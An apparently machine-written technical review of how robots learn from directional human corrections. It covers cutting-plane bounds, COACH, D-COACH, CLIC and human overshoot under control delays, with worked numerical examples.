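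Slicing off the triangle's tip just above the ellipse makes the problem worse, because the ellipse is still the largest that fits but the same cut now leaves 5/8 of the area. The problem also occurs with three weights. A tetrahedron trimmed close to its inscribed sphere on the side away from its base can keep about 0.71 of its volume after a cut, more than the 0.67 the bound allows.

So $K$ is not a strict limit, at least for two or three weights. The volume still shrinks at a steady rate, because half of the ellipsoid lies on the discarded side and the region is never more than $r$ times as large as the ellipsoid in any direction. But this guarantees only that each cut removes at least a fraction $1/(2r^r)$ of the volume, which is an eighth for two weights and very little for five. A designer who needs a firm limit could use the centre of gravity instead, which takes more computation but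 has a bound of 63 per cent that holds even for the triangle.

### When the direction is wrong

The cutting-plane method can't recover from a mistaken correction because it never restores the values it has discarded. In the earlier search between 0 and 8 for a true weight of 5.3, if the person presses the wrong key when the robot tries 4 and asks for less, the robot discards everything above 4, including the true weight. It then tries 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and never gets past 4 even though she asks for more every time. A method that adds a small step to the weights after each correction would recover from the same mistake within a correction or two.

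Even rare mistakes therefore matter over a long search. If one direction in a hundred is wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the true weights remain after 55 cuts is only 58 per cent.

Mistakes should also become more common as the robot improves. Half of all possible corrections stay valid however close the robot gets, but the person has to tell which half. Suppose her error in judging the cup's position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. When the cup is 3 centimetres from where she wants it, she will push the wrong way about once in 700 corrections. At half a centimetre she will do so 31 per cent of the time, and at a millimetre she is nearly guessing. These mistakes don't matter if she leaves the robot alone once it is close enough. But if the program keeps asking until it has had all 55 corrections, the last ones could ruin the search.

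Jin and colleagues handle noisy corrections by averaging them. The person can correct several times during one run, or the robot can repeat the same plan, and the program makes one cut from the average. The assumption then has to hold only for the average correction. With three key presses per cut and an error rate of 1 per cent, at least two of the three have to be wrong to spoil a cut, so the true weights survive 55 cuts about 98 per cent of the time. This takes 165 presses instead of 55. Averaging will not help if the person misunderstands the controls and makes the same mistake every time.

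Averaging can also let the size of a correction affect the result. Suppose someone nudges an arm to the right twice with a force of 1 newton and once, startled, shoves it left with 5. The average is 1 newton to the left, even though two of the three pushes were to the right. Dividing each push by its size before averaging makes them count equally, so the average points right. Jin and colleagues' formula averages the corrections without this step. In their experiments with people, each key produces a correction of fixed size, so a startled person cannot outweigh her earlier presses by pressing harder, as she could with a force sensor.

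Reducing a correction to one sign per axis can turn a valid correction into an invalid one. Suppose the downhill direction is $(3, -5)$ and the person pushes $(4, 1)$. The push is valid because the inner product is $12 - 5 = 7$, which is positive, even though its small second component points the wrong way. Its signs are $(1, 1)$, which give $3 - 5 = -2$, so the program would discard the true weights. Jin and colleagues' simulations also use signs, but take them from the true downhill direction. Those signs are always valid (here, $(1, -1)$ gives $3 + 5 = 8$), so the simulations cannot reveal this problem.

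People can also contradict themselves without making a mistake. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, someone may steer it left on one run and right on the next. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail in these cases, because it requires all corrections to aim at the same desired motion.

### Learning a safety limit

The same kind of cutting can find a boundary that the robot should not cross. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, give the robot a known cost and have it learn the limit. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. A plan $\xi$ is safe when $g_\theta(\xi) \le 0$, where $g_\theta$ is a weighted sum of features. The robot minimises

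$$B(\xi,\theta) = J(\xi) - \gamma\ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big).$$

The logarithmic term grows without limit as the plan approaches the boundary, and $\gamma$ determines how cautious the robot is well inside it.

The method assumes that corrections point downhill on $B$ under the person's own limit. Far from that limit, a valid correction may mainly improve the task, but close to it safety dominates. Each correction produces two cuts, one from its direction, as before, and one from its timing. Xie and colleagues argue that people correct a machine before it does something unsafe, since correcting a car after a crash is pointless. The program therefore discards any limit that the current plan would already have broken. This extracts more information from each correction, but if someone reacts late and corrects an arm that has already crossed her limit, the program will discard her true limit,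 even if the direction of her correction is perfect.

Xie and colleagues also give up the idea of a single true list of weights. They assume a set of acceptable weights that contains a ball of radius $\rho$, and that the whole ball survives every cut. If corrections continued past

$$K = \frac{\ln\!\big(\tau_r\rho^r/\text{Vol}(\Theta_0)\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)},$$

where $\tau_r\rho^r$ is the ball's volume and $\Theta_0$ is the starting box, the remaining region would be smaller than the ball inside it. So the robot must reach an acceptable guess before then. This removes the problem of slivers, since a region that contains the ball cannot be thinner than the ball. The argument still relies on the doubtful $1 - 1/r$, though.

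The stronger result requires more of the person, because each cut through the robot's guess must leave the entire ball on one side. If the guess is at distance $D$ from the centre of a ball of radius $\rho$, the cut's angle in the space of weights can be off by at most $\arccos(\rho/D)$. This limit is 60 degrees when $D$ is twice the radius, but only about 25 degrees when $D$ is 1.1 times the radius. Xie and colleagues' claim that valid corrections always make up half of the possible ones holds for any one list of weights, but not for all the lists in the ball at once. The range of directions that satisfies the guarantee therefore narrows as the robot gets close, the same problem Jin and colleagues raised about the sizes of corrections.

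In simulation, the method needed fewer corrections than its upper limits. Learning two weights for a pendulum took 11.8 corrections on average over 50 runs. Picking each guess at random from the remaining region took 11.9, so with two weights, using the ellipsoid's centre mainly made the number of corrections more predictable. Learning five weights for an arm took 25 to 30 corrections, compared with a limit of 69.

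Xie and colleagues also used the pendulum to compare their method with a program that treats each correction, including its size, as an exact measurement of the gradient. That program needed 240 corrections on average. But the simulated corrections in their study are always plus or minus one. If the other program received these, their sizes contained no information, and the comparison shows only that treating a bare sign as a measurement is a mistake.

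### Noticing that the answer is not there

Xie and colleagues prove that if the starting box contains no acceptable weights, the search region shrinks to zero volume on the edge of the box. For example, if a robot searches between 0 and 4 when the true weight is 5.3, every correction means "more" and the guess rises toward 4. The program therefore checks whether its last guess is very close to an edge and, if so, reports that the box is probably in the wrong place. In a pendulum test with a box that was too small, the guesses moved steadily to the edge and the search stopped after seven corrections.

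The test can miss some problems. When the person searching between 0 and 8 pressed the wrong key, the guess also got stuck just below 4, but checking its distance to 0 and 8 would not reveal the error because 4 is in the middle of the starting interval. The proof also assumes that acceptable weights exist somewhere outside the box. If the person cares about the tilt of the cup and no feature measures tilt, there may be no acceptable weights anywhere, in which case the theorem does not apply.

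Corrections can help an engineer find such gaps. In *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems With Directional Corrections*, Barron and Zhang start from a plan that an expert dislikes and the direction in which the expert would change it. Their method checks whether each component of the cost is consistent with that direction. If a robot arm passes too close to a laptop, for example, moving it away might lower the proximity cost but raise the path-length cost. The engineer can then increase the weight on proximity, and either reduce the weight on path length or redesign that component. If moving away lowers none of the components, no set of positive weights can explain the correction, and the engineer has to add something new to the cost. The method can also tune the parameters automatically until they are consistent with a whole set of corrections.

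### Three tests with people

Xie and colleagues tested their method with 15 people from Arizona State University, who made corrections by keyboard in two simulation games and by hand on a real robot arm. In one game, a drone had to fly through a gate without being given its position, and in the other, an arm had to pass its gripper through a narrow slot. A game trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up. To succeed, the drone had to reach its targets six times in a row.

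| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Gripper and slot (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water (real arm) | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

In the pouring task, a Franka arm carried a watering pot past a sink and had to pour more than 50 grams of water into it without being given the sink's exact position. When someone took hold of the arm, its motors went slack, and the program used the direction of the gripper's displacement as the correction. Unlike a key press, the displacement also had a size, but the program ignored it. Participants taught the arm with the nozzle sealed, then opened it and weighed the water. Xie and colleagues suggest that the real task took fewer corrections because its limit was more forgiving and because people can see a real arm better than one on a screen.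 They attribute the slightly lower success rate partly to novices' caution around the hardware and partly to noise and delay in the recorded corrections.

The guarantee cannot explain these results. The drone's limit had 20 weights, so under the bound each correction removes at least 5 per cent of the volume, and as much as 44 per cent could remain after 16 corrections. The drone succeeded because it did not need to learn most of what the weights could describe. All its targets were higher than the gate, so it kept approaching the top edge and learned only that one. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone places a target below the gate. None of the three tests included a robot that used the size of corrections, so they show that direction can be enough for these tasks, but not whether using size would have helped.

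### Surviving wrong answers

Wrong directions were the main cause of failure in these studies. In one failed trial, a participant mistakenly told the drone to go up at the beginning and could not bring it back. Xie and colleagues suggest filtering out likely mistakes before cutting, or relaxing the cut so that it also keeps weights that violate the inequality slightly:

$$\langle a, -\nabla B\rangle + \epsilon \ge 0.$$

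Here too, the size of a correction would matter unless the program first scaled every correction to the same length. With a fixed $\epsilon$, a correction ten times as large gets a tenth of the tolerance.

A later method, described by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, tolerates some false answers. A person watches two motions and says which is better, and each answer again rules out part of the remaining region. They prove that a single false answer removes the true parameters for good, so they collect answers in batches and assume that at most a certain share of each batch is false. With ten answers and a share of 20 per cent, the true parameters must agree with at least eight, so the program can safely discard only those that agree with fewer, without working out which answers were false.

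The method also works when the scoring formula is a neural network, although the region then has no flat boundaries or convenient centre. The program samples candidates from the region and asks only about pairs of motions on which those candidates disagree. Xie and colleagues report that in simulated control, walking and in-hand manipulation tasks, the method matched or beat existing ones when all answers were correct and did much better when many were wrong.

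The voting rule could also work for corrections, since a valid direction is a comparison too, showing that the plan is better with a slight change that way than without it. The robot would need several corrections before each cut, and the designer would have to estimate in advance how often people make mistakes. A high estimate makes the cuts smaller and the learning slower, but with a low one the program can still permanently discard the true parameters. This happens if three answers in the batch of ten are false, because the true parameters then agree with only seven.

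## How can a policy find the right amount from "more" and "less"?

Each time the person says "more", a robot that learns a policy can raise its action a little in that situation, without having to discard possibilities as a cutting-plane search does. But every "more" is identical, so the robot needs some other way to find out how much more.

A policy can work out the right amount from the order of the corrections. Suppose a car's steering has to change by 10 degrees, and the program starts with a step of 4 degrees and halves it whenever the driver switches between "more" and "less". The driver says "more" three times, which takes the steering to 4, 8 and then 12 degrees. That is too far, so she says "less", and the program moves back by 2 degrees, reaching 10 without her ever giving a number.

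Landing exactly on the target was lucky. If the car needed 10.6 degrees, the steering would go to 4, 8, 12, 10, 11, 10.5, 10.75 and then 10.625, coming within 0.03 degrees after eight answers. Unlike bisection, the method needs no upper limit to start from, but a mistaken answer can slow it down. If the driver wrongly says "less" on her second answer, the steering drops from 4 to 2 degrees, and her next "more" cuts the step to 1. Because the step never grows again, she needs ten answers in total to reach 10 degrees instead of four.

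### A step that grows and shrinks

*An Interactive Framework for Learning Continuous Actions Policies Based on Corrective Feedback* (Celemin and Ruiz del Solar, 2019) describes COACH ("Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans"), a method whose steps can also grow. The person sends $h = +1$ or $h = -1$ for an action, and the program multiplies this by an error size $e$ that the designer fixes in advance. A second model predicts the person's corrections from her earlier ones, and the program takes larger steps where it expects her to keep correcting in the same direction.

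Both models are weighted sums of the same numbers $\phi(s)$, which describe the situation $s$. The policy chooses the action $\theta^{\mathsf T}\phi(s)$, and the prediction is $H(s) = \psi^{\mathsf T}\phi(s)$. After each correction the program updates the prediction, sets the step and changes the policy:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \beta\,\big(h - H(s)\big)\,\phi(s)$$

$$\alpha = |H(s)| + c$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,h\,e\,\phi(s)$$

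Here $\beta$ sets how quickly the prediction follows new corrections, and $c$ keeps the step from shrinking to zero. *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice* (Celemin, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) uses $c = 0.05$ and computes the step from the updated prediction.

The steering example shows how this works. Suppose there is only one situation, with $\phi = 1$, $e = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

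| Correction | Updated prediction $H$ | Change in steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | 0.50 | +2.20 | 2.20 |
| More | 0.75 | +3.20 | 5.40 |
| More | 0.88 | +3.70 | 9.10 |
| More | 0.94 | +3.95 | 13.05 |
| Less | −0.03 | −0.33 | 12.73 |
| Less | −0.52 | −2.26 | 10.46 |

The first "less" hardly moves the steering because it cancels the prediction that the four earlier answers had built up. The second moves it much further. If the driver accepts an error of half a degree, she stops here. If she had mistakenly answered "less" on her second answer, she would still get within a degree of the target after five answers instead of three, because the step recovers as soon as she is consistent again.

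If she keeps correcting, the steering never settles and ends up jumping between about 9.7 and 11.3 degrees. Celemin and colleagues write that alternating corrections make $|H|$ tend to zero, but under the update rule it tends to $\beta/(2-\beta)$, which is a third when $\beta = 0.5$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is about 0.05, so the final jumps shrink to about 0.4 degrees. But the prediction also grows more slowly, so the steering needs seven answers instead of four to first pass 10 degrees.

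COACH's prediction also depends only on the situation. If the driver says "more" at 4 degrees and "less" at 12, the program treats her answers as conflicting, although both are consistent with a target of 10. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, let the prediction depend on the action as well. They use Gaussian processes, models that estimate their own uncertainty, and set the step to

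$$r = \sigma_P(s) + \sigma_H(s,a) + c_r,$$

where $\sigma_P$ is the uncertainty about the right action, $\sigma_H$ the uncertainty about how the person would correct the current one, and $c_r$ a constant. Steps are therefore large where the person has given few corrections and small where she has given many. Wout and colleagues found that this method learned faster than COACH, performed better in the end and tolerated more wrong corrections on simulated control tasks, with both simulated and human teachers.

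### Late reactions

In a fast task, a person's "more" arrives after the action she wanted to change. COACH therefore spreads each correction over several recent situations, using

$$\phi^{\text{cred}} = \sum_i c_i\,\phi(s_{t-i})$$

in place of $\phi(s)$. The weight $c_i$ is the probability that the person was reacting to the situation $i$ steps ago. Celemin and colleagues take this from TAMER, an earlier method for learning from human ratings, which bases the weights on psychological studies of reaction times. If a controller acts ten times a second and people are equally likely to react at any point between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, four past situations each get a weight of one quarter.

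This assigns the correction to the right moment, but a late reaction can still produce too many corrections. Suppose the driver holds down the "more" key and notices 0.4 seconds late that the steering has reached the 10 degrees she wanted. At ten corrections a second, she has sent four too many, and at nearly 4 degrees each they take the steering almost 16 degrees too far. The key doesn't register how hard she presses, but how long she holds it still affects how far the steering moves.

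### What people achieved with COACH

Celemin and Ruiz del Solar tested COACH on four standard learning problems. It learned faster and ended with better results than other interactive methods, conventional reinforcement learning and people who tried to operate the systems themselves. The comparison with human operators matters most here, because someone who cannot supply the right action may still recognise that an action should be larger or smaller. The doctoral thesis *A framework for learning continuous actions from corrective advice* (2018) reports learning 3 to more than 40 times as fast as other techniques, depending on the problem. The range covers all the methods in the thesis, including some that combine COACH with a reward function (a formula that scores each attempt).

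Celemin and colleagues compared signs with full demonstrations by having five people teach a simulated arm to write six letters. Each person first drew every letter five times to give the arm an initial path. They then either drew it five more times or watched the arm write it five times and corrected its path with four keys, two for each axis. The extra drawings reduced the average error by about 40 per cent, and the key presses by 80 per cent. The first corrected run alone reduced it by 73 per cent. One run was enough to change the whole letter because people could correct it at many points, and the program spread each correction smoothly over the next stretch of the path.

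Key presses lack the exact positions that a drawing contains, so the result shows that signs can convey amounts well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including size in the feedback, because people who pressed keys could see where the arm was going wrong and respond to each error, while every new drawing had its own errors. The correct letter was also visible on the screen, which made "too far left" much easier to judge than it would be for a robot carrying coffee.

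When a reward function is available, it can be used for some of the fine-tuning. Celemin and colleagues combine COACH with policy search, which tries random variations of a policy and favours those that earn more reward. In some trials, the person's corrections replace the random variations, and a wrong correction loses influence because it leads to a lower reward. A real robot arm was four times faster at learning to swing a ball into a cup with this combination than with policy search alone.

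### D-COACH and its memory

COACH's policies are weighted sums of numbers that someone has to choose to describe each situation. D-COACH replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that can work from camera images, and it drops the adaptive step. Each correction produces a target, the robot's own action $a^r$ plus $h\,e$, and the network trains towards it. The program also stores the target and trains on it again later.

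*Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* tested this memory with a simulated teacher that sent the sign of the difference between its own action and the robot's. D-COACH learned more with the memory from a teacher who was wrong 20 per cent of the time than it did without the memory from a perfect one. Ten people also taught it to balance a pole on a cart and to drive a simulated racing car, after about five minutes of practice in each task. It learned faster from them than a standard reinforcement learning program did from rewards, but more slowly than it did from the error-free simulated teacher. An experienced teacher trained a driving policy for about 75 minutes, and it averaged 903 points, where 900 counts as solving the task. The best competing program scored 906. Because the 903 came from a single skilled teacher, it shows that sign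 feedback can reach this level but not that a typical user would reach it.

The memory causes trouble when it keeps corrections for too long. In the steering example, a "more" at 0 degrees stores a target of 4 degrees. Once the steering reaches 8 degrees, that target pulls it back down, although the driver has only asked for more. Suppose the program stores every target and the policy always settles on their average. The second "more" stores a target of 8 degrees but moves the steering only to 6, and the $n$th moves it by $4/n$ degrees. Six corrections still bring it to 9.8 degrees. But if the car needed a change of 20 degrees, the driver would have to say "more" 74 times to get within half a degree, compared with five times if every step were 4 degrees.

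Storing only the signs wouldn't solve this, because if the program replayed an old "more" by adding another step to its current action, it would keep pushing the steering up after it had passed 10 degrees. D-COACH instead limits its memory to the latest corrections, 200 for the pole and 1,000 for the racing car. Li and colleagues object that the network then overfits to recent experience and learns less efficiently. A later version, batched D-COACH, trains a second network to predict how the person would correct any action in a given situation, and uses those predictions to compute new targets for the current policy.

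### From one target to a set of acceptable actions

Li and colleagues' own method, CLIC, avoids outdated targets by turning each relative correction into a set of actions that the person might accept, instead of a target. The table below uses the same steering example and assumes that the robot tries 0, 4, 8 and 12 degrees in turn. The setting $\varepsilon$ determines how far beyond the robot's action the set begins, as a fraction of $e$. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $e = 4$, this distance is 1.2 degrees.

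| Robot's action | Correction | D-COACH's target | Actions that CLIC accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | More | 4 | 1.2 or more |
| 4 | More | 8 | 5.2 or more |
| 8 | More | 12 | 9.2 or more |
| 12 | Less | 8 | 10.8 or less |

The D-COACH targets average 8, which is too low. The actions that satisfy all four of CLIC's conditions lie between 9.2 and 10.8, and all four stay true no matter how far the policy moves.

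With several controlled quantities, the set for a relative correction is a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. Its tip is at $a^r + \varepsilon e h$, where $h$ is now a direction of unit length, and the designer chooses its opening angle $\alpha$. The program builds the cone from 128 pairs of actions,

$$a_i^+ = a^r + e\,h, \qquad a_i^- = a^r + \varepsilon e\,h + (1-\varepsilon)\,e\,h_i^-,$$

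where each $h_i^-$ points in a different direction at an angle $\alpha$ from $h$. An action is in the set if it is closer to $a_i^+$ than to $a_i^-$ for every pair. A correction that is off by an angle $\beta$ keeps the right action inside only if $\alpha$ is at least $2\beta$, so a cone of 30 degrees allows for an error of at most 15.

For an absolute correction, CLIC can use a ball around the person's action $a^h$:

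$$\|a - a^h\| \le (1-\varepsilon)\,\|a^r - a^h\|.$$

The ball gets larger with the correction, so it leaves room for overshoot. In the earlier takeover example, the driver wanted 4 degrees left but turned the wheel from 10 degrees left to 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ball extends 4.5 degrees either side of 1 and still contains 4. In general, if the person corrects by $g$ times the error in the right direction, the ball contains the right action when

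$$\frac{1}{2-\varepsilon} \le g \le \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ she can go twice as far as she should, but she cannot stop more than a third short.

### How CLIC trains the policy

CLIC's main policy is a network that assigns every action a probability, so it can represent several good actions in the same situation. In each update, the program samples 512 actions from the policy and gives each a score $p$ between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the set. The score changes smoothly at the edge. The program then multiplies the scores by the policy's own probabilities and trains the policy to match the result:

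$$\pi^{\text{target}}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; p(a\in\hat{\mathcal A}\mid a,s)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

$$\ell = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^{\text{target}}\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta\big).$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal A}$ is the set, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the policy gives probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent to steering angles of 4, 8 and 12 degrees, and after a "more" at 4 degrees these angles score 0.1, 0.9 and 1. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.06, 0.27 and 0.10, which rescale to new probabilities of 14, 63 and 23 per cent. Although 12 degrees has the highest score, 8 degrees becomes the most likely because it started with a higher probability than 12. Using the policy's existing probabilities in this way keeps the effect of earlier corrections. When Li and colleagues gave all sampled actions equal weight instead, the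 policy performed much worse.

A simpler version, CLIC-Explicit, trains a policy that chooses one action per situation. Its loss for one correction is

$$\ell = \sum_i \max\big(0,\; \log\pi_\theta(a_i^-\mid s) - \log\pi_\theta(a_i^+\mid s)\big),$$

which is zero once the action lies inside the cone. An old "more" therefore has no effect on a policy that already satisfies it.

### Results under good and bad feedback

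Li and colleagues tested these methods on four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, placing a nut on a peg, moving a can and lifting an object with two arms. A scripted teacher gave the corrections, and each method trained three times per task, for 160 episodes each time. Two of the methods compared with CLIC, Diffusion Policy and implicit behaviour cloning, treat every correction as an exact target. Diffusion Policy generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, and implicit behaviour cloning uses the same kind of network as CLIC. The table gives average success rates, calculated from the results for each task because some of the paper's printed averages don't match them. For partial feedback, the teacher corrected only one arm at a time, so that row covers only the two-arm task.

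| Feedback | CLIC, cone | CLIC, ball | Diffusion Policy | Implicit behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate absolute | 95% | 97% | 96% | 58% |
| Absolute with random noise | 91% | 94% | 34% | 20% |
| Right size, direction off by 45° | 88% | 96% | 30% | 32% |
| Accurate relative | 93% | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Partial | 99% | 92% | 90% | 0% |

CLIC did no better than Diffusion Policy when takeovers were accurate, but it did better when the corrections were poor. Ambient Diffusion Policy, a variant for corrupted data, succeeded 79 per cent of the time with random noise and 71 per cent with wrong directions, even though Li and colleagues let it use the true actions to model the corruption. A program that learned only to rank the teacher's action above the robot's succeeded 11 per cent of the time with accurate corrections and almost never with noisy ones.

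The random noise grew with the size of the needed correction, but it was as likely to make the teacher's correction too small as too large. None of the tests had a teacher who consistently overshot. Li and colleagues also knew in advance how large the direction errors would be, and widened the cone to 100 degrees, just enough to allow for an error of 45 degrees. In a separate test on the nut task, cones narrower than 90 degrees did worse with those wrong directions, and cones wider than 120 degrees did worse with accurate ones.

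The ball's success when corrections point in the wrong direction is harder to explain. Li and colleagues list $\varepsilon = 1$ for the noisy tests, which by their formula shrinks the ball to a single point. A ball with $\varepsilon = 0$ would contain the right action even if the direction were off by 45 degrees, so the listed value may be a mistake.

The ball was useless with relative corrections because they usually stop far short of the right action. The programs with exact targets failed for a similar reason, because they kept returning to small improvements that the policy had already passed. Batched D-COACH did better, reaching 39 per cent. It is most fairly compared with CLIC-Explicit, which also chooses one action per situation and reached 65 per cent. But CLIC-Explicit did worse on the nut task, with 7 per cent against 24, so sets did not always beat recomputed targets. The cone's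 93 per cent also depended on the more flexible network, which takes about 29 milliseconds to choose an action instead of 1.

On a real robot arm, Li and colleagues used relative corrections to teach CLIC-Explicit to catch a ball swinging on a string, a task too fast for a person to demonstrate with the team's equipment. After 74 minutes, the robot always caught the ball within two attempts, and on the first attempt 40 per cent of the time. To teach the robot to pour marbles from a bottle into a small bowl, the teacher took over completely during the first 16 episodes, then switched to relative corrections for small adjustments. Success rose from 60 per cent at episode 26 to 90 per cent at episode 41. Li and colleagues did not compare this with a teacher who kept taking over, so the improvement may have come from more practice rather than the switch.

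### What the fixed step still controls

In COACH, the designer's choice of $e$ limits both speed and precision. A single correction can change the action by at most $(1+c)\,e$, which is 4.2 degrees in the steering example, so a change of 100 degrees takes at least 24 corrections. A larger $e$ would speed this up, but the final jumps around the target would grow in proportion.

In CLIC, $e$ affects which actions the program rules out but no longer sets how far the policy moves. If the car steers 9 degrees and the driver says "more", the cone of allowed actions begins at 10.2 degrees and excludes the correct angle, 10. This breaks a condition of Li and colleagues' convergence proof, which requires every set to contain at least one good action. Smooth scoring at the cone's edge reduces the harm from this error. A smaller $\varepsilon$ also helps, but each correction then rules out less.

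Their simulations avoided this problem because the teacher corrected the robot only when its action was more than 0.2 away from the right one, and $e$ was also 0.2, a tenth of each action's range. The corrected step was therefore never bigger than the robot needed. People might also correct smaller errors, so to keep the right action inside the cone, a designer has to make $\varepsilon e$ smaller than the smallest error people are likely to correct.

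## Do people overshoot when they steer a machine or take over from it?

People who steer a machine tend to overshoot when they see the results late, and probably also when the controls respond more strongly than they expect. Without either problem, a quick reach towards a target falls short more often than it overshoots. The equipment, as well as the person using it, therefore affects how far a designer can trust the size of a correction.

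### Why a delay makes people go too far

Suppose a person moves a remote gripper with a joystick and sees the video half a second late. The gripper has to travel 10 centimetres, and it moves at 5 centimetres a second while she holds the stick. She lets go as soon as she sees it arrive.

| Time | Gripper's position | Position on her screen | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 0 cm | 0 cm | Pushes the stick |
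| 1.0 s | 5 cm | 2.5 cm | Keeps pushing |
| 2.0 s | 10 cm | 7.5 cm | Keeps pushing |
| 2.5 s | 12.5 cm | 10 cm | Lets go |
| 3.0 s | 12.5 cm | 12.5 cm | Sees that it went too far |

During the last half second of the push, she is correcting an error that is already gone but still shows on the screen. If she then steers back until the screen shows 10 centimetres, the gripper stops at 7.5, and it can keep swinging between 7.5 and 12.5 as she corrects it.

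The overshoot equals the speed multiplied by the delay, here 2.5 centimetres. It doesn't depend on the size of the error, so it would be just as large if the gripper had to move only 3 centimetres. A robot that learned from such corrections might therefore never settle. She could cut the overshoot to half a centimetre by moving the gripper at 1 centimetre a second, but the movement would take ten seconds.

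To avoid overshoot at full speed, she would have to predict where the gripper will be. *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961) describes what this would require of someone on Earth driving a vehicle on the moon. A signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so the driver sees where the vehicle was 1.3 seconds ago, and her next command will reach it 1.3 seconds from now. To choose that command well, she has to remember all the commands she sent over the past 2.6 seconds and add their effects to what she sees.

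*Effects of Time Delay in the Visual Feedback Loop* (Leslie, 1966) describes a computer that predicted where the vehicle would be one delay later and drew a small ellipse there on the driver's screen. The ellipse responded to the steering wheel immediately. It raised the top speed at which people could drive the test courses from at most 2 miles an hour to nearly 5. The drivers' main problem therefore seems to have been missing information, since a general habit of steering too far would have remained when they used the predictor.

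Much shorter delays also cause overshoot. In *Visuomotor adaptation to constant and varying delays in a target acquisition task*, Beech, Stanton Fraser and Gilchrist (2025) asked 32 students to click on targets with a mouse as quickly and accurately as possible. For half the students, the cursor lagged 167 milliseconds behind the mouse, and for the others the lag varied between 67 and 267 milliseconds. Both groups often went past the target at first and had to come back. At the students' usual average speed of 20 centimetres a second, the cursor travels 3.3 centimetres in 167 milliseconds, about four times the radius of the target. The actual overshoots were probably smaller, since people slow down as they arrive.

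Overshoot was also common before the researchers added the delay. In 6.5 of every 15 movements, the cursor passed the far side of the target at some point. The computer already had a lag of about 90 milliseconds, but that is typical and the students were presumably used to it. People hurrying with an ordinary mouse evidently overshoot often, even if they end up clicking in the right place.

### Position control, rate control and oscillation

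A mouse uses position control, where the hand's position sets the cursor's position. The joystick in the gripper example uses rate control, where the stick's position sets the gripper's speed. Delay should be harder to handle with rate control, because the operator can feel how fast she has told the gripper to go but has to use the video or count seconds to judge how far it has gone. With position control, she can feel how far her hand has moved and stop without waiting for the video. She can still overshoot if she relies on the video anyway, as the students did with the mouse.

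People don't usually hold a stick at one speed until they arrive. They slow down as they get closer, which a simple model can represent as

$$\dot x(t) = -k\,x(t-\tau).$$

Here $x$ is the remaining error, $\tau$ is the delay and $k$ is how strongly the person responds to the error she sees. If $k$ is 2 per second, she moves at 20 centimetres a second when she sees an error of 10 centimetres. The machine overshoots if $k\tau$ is greater than $1/e$, about 0.37. If $k\tau$ is greater than $\pi/2$, about 1.57, each swing is larger than the one before. With $k = 2$, overshoot begins at a delay of 0.18 seconds, and the swings start to grow at 0.79 seconds. If she responds half as strongly, both of these delays double.

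If the stick sets acceleration instead of speed, the swings grow at any delay unless the person responds to the machine's speed as well as its position. Adams accounted for this in an experiment where two engineering students used a knob to track a moving line, with delays from a quarter of a second to six seconds. A notch let them feel where zero speed was when the knob set speed, but not when it set acceleration, so he added a lamp that went out at zero speed, without any delay.

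Something similar can happen in an aircraft, because moving the stick tilts the aircraft first and changes its height or sideways position only later. The pilot's corrections can fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it swinging, which engineers call pilot-induced oscillation. Even a correction that is the right size for the error the pilot sees makes the swing worse if it takes effect when the aircraft is already on its way back. A program that recorded these stick movements would log large corrections in alternating directions, and their size would reflect the timing of the system more than where the pilot wanted to go.

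Delay can also make remotely controlled equipment unstable when the controls push back on the operator's hand (force feedback). *Motion Scaling Solutions for Improved Performance in High Delay Surgical Teleoperation* (2019) notes that both theory and experiments have shown this.

### Moving and waiting

Many people avoid overshoot by changing how they work. In an early experiment, Sheridan and Ferrell's *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* measured how long a simple remote task took with a delay, and found that this could sometimes be predicted from how people performed without one. Ferrell's *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965) then found that most operators developed an effective strategy on their own. They made one movement, stopped, waited to see the result, and then made the next.

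Ferrell's delays ranged from 0.3 to 3 seconds, and according to Leslie, eight of the nine operators consistently chose to move and then wait. Moving slowly without stopping was also possible, but it was more frustrating, and operators made wrong corrections if they lost track of their recent movements. By waiting, they stayed accurate enough for difficult tasks but took longer. A job that takes 10 seconds without a delay takes about 24 seconds with four waits of 3.5 seconds each.

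In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) had three participants stack blocks and fit pegs into holes with a 3.5-second delay, using a mechanical arm that copied their arm and hand movements. He confirmed that completion time grew in proportion to the number of waits. The delay mainly slowed the final positioning, where people need the most feedback.

When a vehicle is moving, the driver has less time to wait and see the effect of each correction. Leslie describes a test in which a remotely controlled vehicle travelled at 2.7 feet (about 80 centimetres) a second. The driver kept it on target 98 per cent of the time without a delay, but only 25 per cent with a delay of two seconds. Drivers still tried to work in steps, turning the wheel in a burst and then, if they could, waiting to see what happened.

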